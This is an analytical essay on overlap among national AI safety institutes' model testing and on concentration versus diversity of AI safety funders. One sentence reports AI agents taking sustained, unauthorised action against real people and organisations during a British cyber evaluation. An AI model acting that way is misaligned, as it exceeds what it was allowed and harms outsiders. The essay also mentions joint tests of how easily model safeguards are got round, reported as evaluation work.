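The institutes also do different jobs. Britain's institute tests models before release, does its own research and gives grants. The EU's AI Office is a regulator. The American centre is industry's main point of contact in government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assesses foreign AI systems and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". No other member could do the last of these on its behalf.

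### Why test the same model twice?

Some testing has to stay national because it is secret, and other governments can't rely on results they aren't allowed to see. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

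Ministers also want advice about their own country's systems, and few governments would let a foreign institute search their networks for weaknesses. Two British government pilot projects used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The institutes could share much of the rest of their work. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on which government tests it. Institutes could also share the software they use for tests, their methods for scoring results and most alignment research. In these areas, a second institute mainly adds a check on the first.

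Microsoft's agreements with the two largest testing partners, the American and British institutes, seem to include both repeated and new work. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give models to both institutes for testing before release. Microsoft planned to work with the American institute on better methods for attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It planned to work with the British institute on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. The chatbot research seems to be new, while the tests of dangerous capabilities could easily overlap.

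Nobody seems to have published how much work repeated testing takes for developers or institutes. The next table uses invented figures to compare three ways for ten institutes to learn about one model. Suppose a full test takes an institute 200 person-days, and takes the developer 20 to set up access, answer questions and check the report. An institute that doesn't run a full test spends 40 person-days on questions specific to its country, and the developer spends four helping it.

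| | Institutes' person-days | Developer's person-days |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ten run full tests | 2,000 | 200 |
| Two run full tests, eight add their own questions | 720 | 72 |
| One runs a full test, nine add their own questions | 560 | 56 |

Having a second institute check the first takes only 160 extra person-days. If the other eight also ran full tests, they would add 1,280 person-days, or almost six person-years, for a single model. The real waste must be smaller, because most of the ten institutes don't fully test every new model.

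Repeated tests also take time. If one government insists on going first, either the next institute has less time before the release date or the developer has to delay the release. Each institute that repeats a dangerous test also risks it going wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

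Two of the network's members have published advice that would reduce the overlap. France's institute recommends asking which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it, before spending much on the test. Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible about evaluations while holding back hazardous material, such as biological datasets. Publishing matters because an institute that can't see how another reached a result may have to repeat the test to find out whether to trust it. But institutes can publish least about the most dangerous capabilities, which are also the ones several governments most want to test.

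### What the joint tests found

The network ran its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest up to then.

Singapore led the half about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and could choose from about 1,200 tools. Two other models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people from the participating countries checked the judgements in their own languages.

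In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases, slightly better than in other languages overall, though not in every category. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Models had reached about 99% in some parts of the earlier test, but that test used conversations instead of agents, and its models and topics were also different.

The two AI judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. These errors are large compared with the small difference between English and the other languages. An institute that used only an AI judge could therefore mistake the judge's weakness in Korean for a weakness in the agent. Avoiding this mistake requires people who read Korean well, and one institute is unlikely to employ good readers of all nine languages. This is a strong reason for governments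 to divide the work among themselves.

In the cybersecurity half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same two public benchmarks. All three began with ten attempts at each task, the same amount of randomness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt. Each then changed different settings, while other members helped read the transcripts.

One model became less accurate when its answers were allowed more randomness, but the other hardly changed. Two institutes with different default settings could therefore disagree about how much the models differed in accuracy, even if neither had made a mistake. Doubling the token limit led to almost no extra successes. The models had run into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

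The cybersecurity test covered only two models and a few variations, so it doesn't show which settings are best in general. But it does show why repeating another institute's test may be uninformative. Unless both institutes publish their settings, nobody can tell whether a different result means that the first was wrong. The network had already found in earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Its 2026 guidance on choosing settings, comparing scores and keeping records may prevent more needless repetition than another joint test would.

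The United States isn't on the published lists of participants for the second or third test. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says ten countries took part, but those lists have nine participants, so it isn't completely clear who took part.

### Joint British and American evaluations

Britain and the United States have worked together more directly on individual models. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its biological, cyber and software abilities and how easily users could get round its safeguards. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* notes that this was the American institute's first evaluation of any kind, whereas the British institute had already worked with Anthropic on the previous version. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber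 tasks but only 36% of those at apprentice level. Its safeguards failed in some cases, which was consistent with earlier research.

A month later, the two institutes published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 (AI Security Institute). In 2026 they assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so the institutes didn't need its developer's cooperation.

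A joint evaluation produces one report instead of two, but it saves work only if the institutes divide the tests between them. Neither institute seems to have published how many staff days their joint evaluation saved. Even if it saved none, a new institute can learn from a more experienced one, as the US institute presumably did in 2024.

Shared software probably saves more work. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free, open-source program for testing AI models. It handles the steps nearly every test needs: sending tasks to a model, letting the model use tools, scoring the answers and keeping a log. METR had built its own system, Vivaria, but switched to Inspect for the January 2026 update of its time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

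Suppose, for illustration, that nine groups would each need two engineer-years to build such a program, but only half an engineer-year to adapt Inspect. Sharing Inspect would save them 13.5 engineer-years in total, minus any extra work the British institute does to maintain it for outsiders. Each new group that starts testing models would add to the saving. But a bug in Inspect could distort everyone's results in the same way, so a few important tests should still use other software.

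The British institute has also released smaller tools. One of them, optstop, ends a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing power, including when institutes repeat each other's tests, but it doesn't prevent the repetition.

### The Alignment Project

Governments can also share the work of choosing grants. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF).

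The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about one grant for every 13 applications. The winners are in eight countries (DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

Applicants first completed a form, with a combined limit of 1,200 words for the three main answers. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. If the form took five hours and the full proposal another 40, which are guesses, applicants spent about 8,000 hours, or 134 hours per grant. At £40 an hour, that time would be worth 1.2% of the £27 million. If several governments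 had run separate competitions instead, many of the same people would have written several proposals.

The second round hasn't happened as planned. In February both the institute and its parent department said it would open in the summer of 2026. The institute now says on the project's page, without giving a reason, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). Some of the team behind the fund left for Resolution this year, which may or may not be connected.

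The best evidence on whether the backers added money or only moved it comes from OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains its contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). OpenAI wrote that its money created no new selection process and let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The average grant is £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 grants. The £12 million that arrived after the launch would pay for about 27 of the 60.

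The later money increased the number of grants in this round with almost no extra overhead. It is harder to say how much it increased alignment research as a whole, because nobody seems to have published what the backers would have done otherwise. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF already fund AI safety, so they would probably have given much of their contribution to other safety projects. OpenAI might have spent its share on its own safety team, outside grants or something unrelated to safety.

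Canada's case suggests that the funders pooled less of the money than the total implies. Two projects by researchers at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, were funded through a research programme that Canada's AI safety institute runs with CIFAR, a research charity. Amii (2026) says that four Canadian researchers were chosen. The Canadian programme might have funded the same people without the Alignment Project, perhaps after a separate competition. The fund's guidance also allows each backer to score applications by its own criteria. In such cases, the coalition is partly a shared application process, which saves time but doesn't necessarily add money.

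The fund judged first-stage proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely usefulness and the strength of the team. These criteria do not cover whether the project would go ahead without a grant. The same institute's Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project, however, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). Applicants have a reason to promise this whether or not it is true, but a funder could at least check which other grants they have applied for.

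The projects probably differ a good deal. One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for the Scientist AI system it was already developing. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. A third went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on making AI training more predictable. LawZero might have done some of its project without the grant. Attracting two prominent economists to alignment looks more like an addition to the field, unless they had already planned to work on it.

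The 41 shortlisted applicants who got no grant would be a useful comparison group, like the unsuccessful applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's study of NIH grants. The institute already requires a final report from every winner, and it could send the 41 a short questionnaire at very little cost.

### If one government changes course

Overlapping institutes are less wasteful if one of them may stop working or lose its independence. The American centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". But a March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of American AI, competition with China and the protection of American systems, alongside secure deployment. In autumn 2026 it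 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

Its leadership has changed even more often. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director within days of his appointment, reportedly after learning he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and NIST's director has run the centre since (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money.

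The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it has still published some work. NIST recently listed new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and the centre's 2026 publications include assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The more worrying possibility is that the centre will publish its findings about Chinese models but not American ones. A government that had relied entirely on the centre would then know much less about the models its citizens use most.

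Britain's institute has continued to test American models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its leadership has also changed. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Separate institutes therefore offer some protection against a change of government or leadership in one country.

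But Britain still needs American companies to provide the models it tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute regained access in October and is now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long access would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

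In an invented example, two institutes each have a 20% chance of being unable to publish useful tests in a given year. If their problems are unrelated, both fail in 4% of years. If there is also a 10% chance that a decision in Washington stops both, by silencing one and cutting off the other's access, the chance of losing both rises to 13.6%. Founding more institutes outside the United States protects the public less than it seems to, because even ten institutes that depend on the same permission can lose access together. They could still test open-weight models, and a legal right to test any model sold in their country would make them less dependent on that permission.

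The argument for separate institutes also doesn't require each of them to do everything. Two or three with enough staff and computing power to test the most advanced models would be able to check each other's work. The rest could contribute languages, local knowledge and tests of the systems their own governments use, as most of them did in the third joint test. Britain and Canada may be moving in this direction. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that in October 2026 they agreed to exchange evaluation methods regularly, but only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing.

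## Is one large funder better than several?

Having several AI safety institutes gives some protection if one government changes course. In 2026 Jack Lewars made a similar case for having several large funders. He compared two versions of 2027 with the same total funding, one where Coefficient Giving is twice as big and one where there are two Coefficient Givings of its current size, and he preferred the second. Lewars founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and he also manages a small global health fund, so he would gain if new donors spread their money more widely. He admits this conflict of interest and suggests that readers discount his arguments accordingly.

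If Coefficient doubled its AI safety grants and the other funders on Manifund's list kept to their 2026 plans, the effective number of funders would fall to just under 2. If a second funder the size of Coefficient gave the extra money instead, the effective number would rise to 3.8.

Lewars cares less about the number of funders than about whether another one could become a grantee's main funder if the first stopped funding it. Few could do this for Coefficient's largest grantees. Coefficient's latest grant to Redwood Research is worth more than $35 million a year, and replacing it would require more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its 2026 main round.

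This dependence gives individual programme officers a lot of power, because their uncertain judgements can decide whether a grantee survives. Grantees also adapt before anyone has made a decision. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He also worries about blind spots, because he expects people in separate organisations to make fewer of the same mistakes than people who share an office. A scandal or a fall in one donor's wealth could hurt most grantees at once, as the collapse of FTX did on a smaller scale. A second Coefficient would need different donors to reduce that risk, because Moskovitz and Tuna would have less money for both if Meta's share price fell.

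Lewars also argues that one organisation is rarely good at making both $100,000 grants and $100 million grants, which need different amounts of checking, deadlines and attitudes to risk. He would like small funders to start projects and larger ones to take over funding those that work. That is a good reason to have funders of different sizes, but not to have two of Coefficient's size, since both would be tempted to make the largest grants.

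Finally, he worries that one organisation couldn't spend the money expected from AI company shares quickly enough. As a very rough rule, he doubts that any large funder can more than double its grantmaking in a year. Coefficient's AI commitments are on course to nearly triple in 2026, so the rule already looks too strict for a single cause. However, it is too early to know how good the new grants are.

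### A market with one buyer

Lewars compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A single buyer buys less, and pays less, than competing buyers would. The textbook case is a mine that is the only employer in its town. Suppose it employs ten people at $100 a day and would have to offer $110 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the eleventh worker adds $210 to the daily wage bill: $110 for the new worker and $10 more for each of the other ten. The mine therefore won't hire someone whose work would bring in $150 a day, even though that person would accept $110.

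Much of this doesn't apply to grantmaking. The mine's owners keep whatever they save on wages, whereas Coefficient is trying to give money away and is encouraging its grantees to pay more. It also has to compete for researchers with AI companies, universities and governments.

Competition among funders also works differently from competition in ordinary markets, where a customer who buys a bad product finds out by using it and goes elsewhere. Funders don't use the research they pay for, and the people it is supposed to protect don't choose it. If two funders compete for the same famous team, they may raise its budget or ask it fewer questions without getting any more research.

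The analogy works better for which projects research groups propose. A farmer with one possible buyer grows what that buyer wants. A research group that expects Coefficient to provide most of its budget has a similar reason to choose topics that Coefficient likes. This effect would be hard to detect, because a project that a group never proposes won't appear among rejected applications.

### Coefficient's case for other funders

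Lewars quotes a claim from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that, when outside donors ask for advice, Coefficient can typically recommend grants it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main donor. A marginal grant is the least promising one that Good Ventures is still willing to fund, so the comparison isn't with its average grant.

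Coefficient Giving offers four reasons:

- Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that Coefficient considers outstanding. Some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy are an example.
- Many organisations need several funders. A group that works on European policy benefits from having European money, and many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source.
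- Coefficient has blind spots. It was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) was already funding some of that research.
- The whole field is short of money. Philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024.

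The refused opportunities and the need for several funders could explain why outside donors get more for their money. The general shortage of funding doesn't, because it makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable too. Coefficient's blind spots don't explain it either, since Coefficient can't recommend opportunities it has overlooked, but they are a reason for donors to look for grants without its help.

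Coefficient also describes an implicit match. If a grantee wants no more than half of its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from another funder lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its matching dollar on something else. If a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good and a dollar to the grantee does 2, the outside donor's dollar brings the grantee $2, which does 4 units of good, and takes $1 from a marginal grant, which would have done 1. The net gain is 3. If the grantee is no better than the marginal grant, the net gain is 2 − 1 = 1, so the match adds nothing to what the outside donor's dollar would have done alone.

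Coefficient has an interest in attracting these donors. Its article invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, and its partnerships team was already advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money Coefficient directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled that year, to over $200 million across all causes. Coefficient doesn't show how it calculated the claim of two to five times, so outsiders can't check it. In the claim's favour, Coefficient is admitting that its main donor's marginal grants are much worse than the alternatives, and the article also recommends AISTOF and Longview Philanthropy, which advise donors independently.

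The claim also dates from October 2025. Other donors have probably filled some of the gaps since then, which would reduce the multiple. But Good Ventures is giving far more, so its marginal grants may have become less cost-effective, which would increase the multiple.

Even if the claim is right, a donor who follows Coefficient's advice adds money but not a second opinion. Warren Buffett did something similar in 2006, when he pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of setting up his own foundation. The Gates Foundation gained a great deal of money with no extra overhead, but only one organisation chose the grants. Lewars thinks a separate Buffett foundation would have been better.

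The need for several funders is clearest in politics. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that American politicians are more likely to listen to a case for AI safety if it comes from donors and groups acceptable to their own side, and that a few similar funding groups are easy to attack. Leicht takes seriously the view that one well-funded campaign with one strategy can achieve more, but thinks extra money does little in a bitterly contested race. Only part of this argument about political spending applies to research. Who paid for a test doesn't affect whether a method detects deception in an AI model, though a politician may want to know who paid before believing the result.

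### FAR.AI's five funders

A second funder makes a group less likely to lose its whole budget, but doesn't reduce its expected loss. If each funder has an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, a group with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. A group that gets half its budget from each of two funders has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half, which it might survive by shrinking. The expected loss is 10% of the budget in both cases.

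*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for the research nonprofit's 2025 commitments: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It expects diversified funding to help it offer long-term jobs, stay independent and cope if it loses a source of funding.

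How well FAR.AI could cope with losing a funder depends on the size of each contribution, which it doesn't disclose. If all five funders provided $6 million, losing Coefficient would cost FAR.AI a fifth of the money. If Coefficient provided $24 million and the others $1.5 million each, FAR.AI's effective number of funders would be only 1.5, and losing Coefficient would cost it four-fifths of the money.

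FAR.AI's five funders may also be less independent or less permanent than they look. Coefficient has supported CSET, so some of CSET's money may come from the same donors. The AI Safety Fund seems to be winding down, and Schmidt Sciences has lost the head of its AI safety programme. SFF's contribution was probably independent of Coefficient's, because Tallinn was the only donor to SFF's 2025 round. FAR.AI is still safer than it would be with Coefficient alone, because if Coefficient stopped funding it, the others could keep paying some of its staff while it looked for more money.

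### What a second Coefficient would cost

Lewars accepts that setting up new large funders would be messy. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them from existing ones. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff explain that they closed an open call for proposals to concentrate on finding people to fill important gaps, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted. They would have preferred to do both. If ten of them left for a similar new funder, Coefficient might have to close something else.

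Lewars suggests hiring more widely, and notes that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs. Many of them will know how to run a grant programme, but few could tell a good interpretability proposal from a bad one without help. A wider search would also bring in people with different views, whereas a second Coefficient staffed by people from the first might miss the same things. Lewars concedes that less experienced funders would probably choose worse grants at first. He also suggests expanding mid-sized funders, which already have staff and a track record.

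The loss of economies of scale looks less serious. If a second Coefficient duplicated $10 million a year of spending on lawyers, accountants and software, that would be 1% of $1 billion in grants, and slightly better grant choices would make up for it. Applicants might have another form to fill in, though two large funders could agree to accept the same one.

Funders also sometimes pay for the same thing twice. Lewars says two of them have been known to write large cheques to the same organisation. The organisation can save the extra money for the following year, so it isn't necessarily wasted, but another project has to wait. Two funders of Coefficient's size could prevent most of this by telling each other about large grants before approving them.

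### The unilateralist's curse

More funders also make it more likely that one of them will fund a harmful project. For example, a safety group might publish a dangerous-capability test that helps the people it was meant to stop. Lewars considers this a serious objection.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a harmful project can go ahead even when everyone means well. In its model, several people can each carry out a project without the others' consent. Each estimates the project's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person determines whether the project happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the value the most. For example, many people could have introduced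 wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859.

If each of N funders has the same independent chance, p, of backing a harmful project, then:

**chance that at least one backs it = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

At p = 5%, the chance that at least one funder backs the project is 5% with one funder, 23% with five (1 − 0.95^5) and 54% with 15. Fifteen is slightly more than the number of large funders Lewars has in mind.

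The problem is worst for projects that are only mildly harmful. If funders' errors follow a normal distribution, each funder has a 5% chance of backing a project whose harm is about 1.6 times the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. When the harm equals the standard deviation, that chance rises to 16%, and the chance that at least one of five funders backs the project is 58%. Almost every funder would recognise a very harmful project, so adding funders makes less difference there, although even a small chance of funding matters if the harm would be catastrophic.

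By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to get money when there are several funders than when there is one. If each funder wrongly rejects it 60% of the time, all five reject it only 8% of the time (0.6^5). The next table combines the two examples and adds rules under which a project needs more than one supporter.

| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---:|---:|
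| One funder decides | 5% | 40% |
| Any one of five is enough | 23% | 92% |
| Two of five must agree | 2% | 66% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.1% | 32% |

Whether five independent funders are better than one depends on how many proposals are harmful and how much damage they do. With 90 good proposals and 10 harmful ones, moving from one funder to five adds 47 good projects and 1.8 harmful ones on average. That is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than about 27 times as much damage as a good project does good. This assumes that the funders can afford every project that any of them likes. A mediocre paper wouldn't do nearly that much damage, but instructions for making a biological weapon could easily do more.

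In this example, requiring a second supporter produces fewer harmful projects and more good ones than a single funder would. Coefficient's occasional one-for-one matching offers have some of this effect, since a match pays out only if someone else also supports the project. A majority vote, one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues discuss, almost eliminates harmful grants, but it usually rejects good projects too, because each of these funders is more likely to reject a good project than accept it. Getting two approvals also takes longer, which is hard on a researcher who wants $10,000.

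Instead of voting, funders can share what they know before deciding, or each can raise its own standard in case it is the most optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, where projects' true values vary as much as the errors in judging them, each of four people should go ahead only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. If only one funder wants to support a risky project, it should ask what the others have noticed.

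The opposite problem arises when any one funder can block a project. If a good project needs money from all five funders and each approves it 40% of the time, it goes ahead only 1% of the time. Splitting Coefficient into many small funders could therefore make large projects almost impossible to start, but two funders that could each pay for a whole project wouldn't have this problem.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice, because progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by making overly deferential scholars bolder. Whether AI safety funders are currently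 too timid or too bold surely varies by project. A strange mathematical theory of alignment does little harm if it fails, so one enthusiastic funder should usually be enough, but research that creates dangerous information needs agreement from more funders.

### Funders who take the same advice

All these figures assume that funders judge projects independently. If all five always follow the same adviser, they act like one funder, and a harmful project gets money 5% of the time and a good one 40%. If they follow that adviser on half of all projects and judge the rest independently, the figures are 14% and 66%. Shared advice therefore reduces both the danger and the benefit of having several funders.

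Many AI safety funders get advice from the same sources. Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and Longview and the head of AISTOF advise others. A list of donors therefore makes the field look more diverse than it is, although donors sometimes ignore their advisers' recommendations.

Sharing a donor has a similar effect if the donor sets limits. If Moskovitz doesn't want his money going to a certain kind of group, both Coefficient and SFF have less to offer it. But SFF's recommenders form their own opinions, so his money can still reach projects that Coefficient's staff would have overlooked. Moskovitz adds more independent judgement by giving to SFF than he would by funding a second organisation that copied Coefficient's decisions.

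### Evidence from science funding

No study has compared one funder with several in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from other sciences and from foreign aid.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed the arguments and evidence in 92 papers on whether to give large grants to a few researchers or smaller ones to many. Nineteen of the papers compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants either brought no improvement or brought improvements that levelled off or shrank above a certain size. The other two found that larger grants helped, but didn't test whether the benefit eventually shrank.

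The level of funding at which returns diminish differed greatly between two of the NIH's institutes. Berg studied 2,938 grants from one of them and found that a laboratory's output rose only modestly with funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At the other, Doyle and colleagues found that returns to basic research began to diminish only above about $4.5 million. These limits are for medical laboratories, so Coefficient can't use them to judge whether $160 million is too much for Resolution, a whole organisation that also has to pay for computing.

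Most of the studies measured publications or citations, many covered North American biomedicine, and almost all were observational. Seventeen results in the same direction are still fairly persuasive. Smaller grants may also look worse than they are if unusual ideas get fewer citations than they deserve.

But the review is about how many researchers receive the money, not how many funders give it. One funder can spread its money widely, as BlueDot Impact has done with its 1,276 grants, and several funders can all support the same few people. Aagaard and colleagues warn that this overlap is particularly likely when funders use similar standards of excellence and don't know each other's decisions.

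Two of the reviewed studies compared papers' funding sources with their citations. Yan, Wu and Song found that the number of funding sources behind a paper was a weak predictor of its citations. Gök, Rigby and Shapira found that papers with a greater variety of funders were cited more, but papers with more funding sources per author were cited less. Neither result is strong evidence for having more funders, because good researchers may attract several.

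### Evidence from foreign aid

In *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, Knack and Rahman (2007) studied the number of donors more directly, asking whether having many weakens the civil service in countries that receive aid. In their model, a donor can hire government administrators to manage its own projects, which leaves fewer for everyone else's. A donor with a large share of the country's projects hires fewer administrators, because hiring more would harm its other projects. A donor that cares about other donors' projects also hires fewer.

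They tested the model across countries using an index of bureaucratic quality, which covers 1982 to 2001 according to the paper's World Bank version. Bureaucratic quality tended to decline more where aid was split among many donors. This is a correlation, so something else, such as a political crisis, could have both attracted more donors and weakened the civil service.

Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?*, studied health aid and child survival between 1990 and 2010. They argued that donors with different perspectives can help a country choose better policies, but too many donors become a burden. Countries with a moderate number of donors did better than those with few or many. They used the generalised method of moments, a statistical technique economists often choose when cause and effect might run both ways, as they would if high child mortality attracted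 donors.

*Harmony or Cacophony?* (2024) complicates both findings. Across 152 countries, having more donors seemed to improve child survival and governance. Within Sierra Leone and Nigeria, areas with more donors had better governance but worse health outcomes.

The governance results conflict most clearly, since Knack and Rahman found weaker bureaucracies where there were more donors. Both findings could be right, because the studies cover different periods and a government can become more accountable while its offices lose their best administrators. The health results may differ because more donors bring more ideas to a national ministry but get in each other's way when they work in the same district. Donors may also choose the districts where health is worst, which would make them look harmful even if they were helping.

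Han and Koenig-Archibugi's result doesn't give an ideal number of funders for AI safety. The average aid recipient had 12 donors in 1995 and 30 in 2013, counting international bodies as well as governments. The 13 funders on Manifund's list would fall within that range, but an effective number of about three makes AI safety look more like a country with few donors. Child survival is also much easier to measure than progress in AI safety, so aid donors have a better chance of noticing which of their ideas worked.

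Knack and Rahman's mechanism applies to AI safety better than their numbers do. If a new funder with 1% of the money hires the head of a training programme, it gets a good grantmaker, while most of the harm from weakening the programme falls on other funders. If Coefficient made the same hire, it would damage an organisation it probably funds. A second funder of Coefficient's size would have some of the same reason to avoid such hires, while a dozen small funders would have much less.
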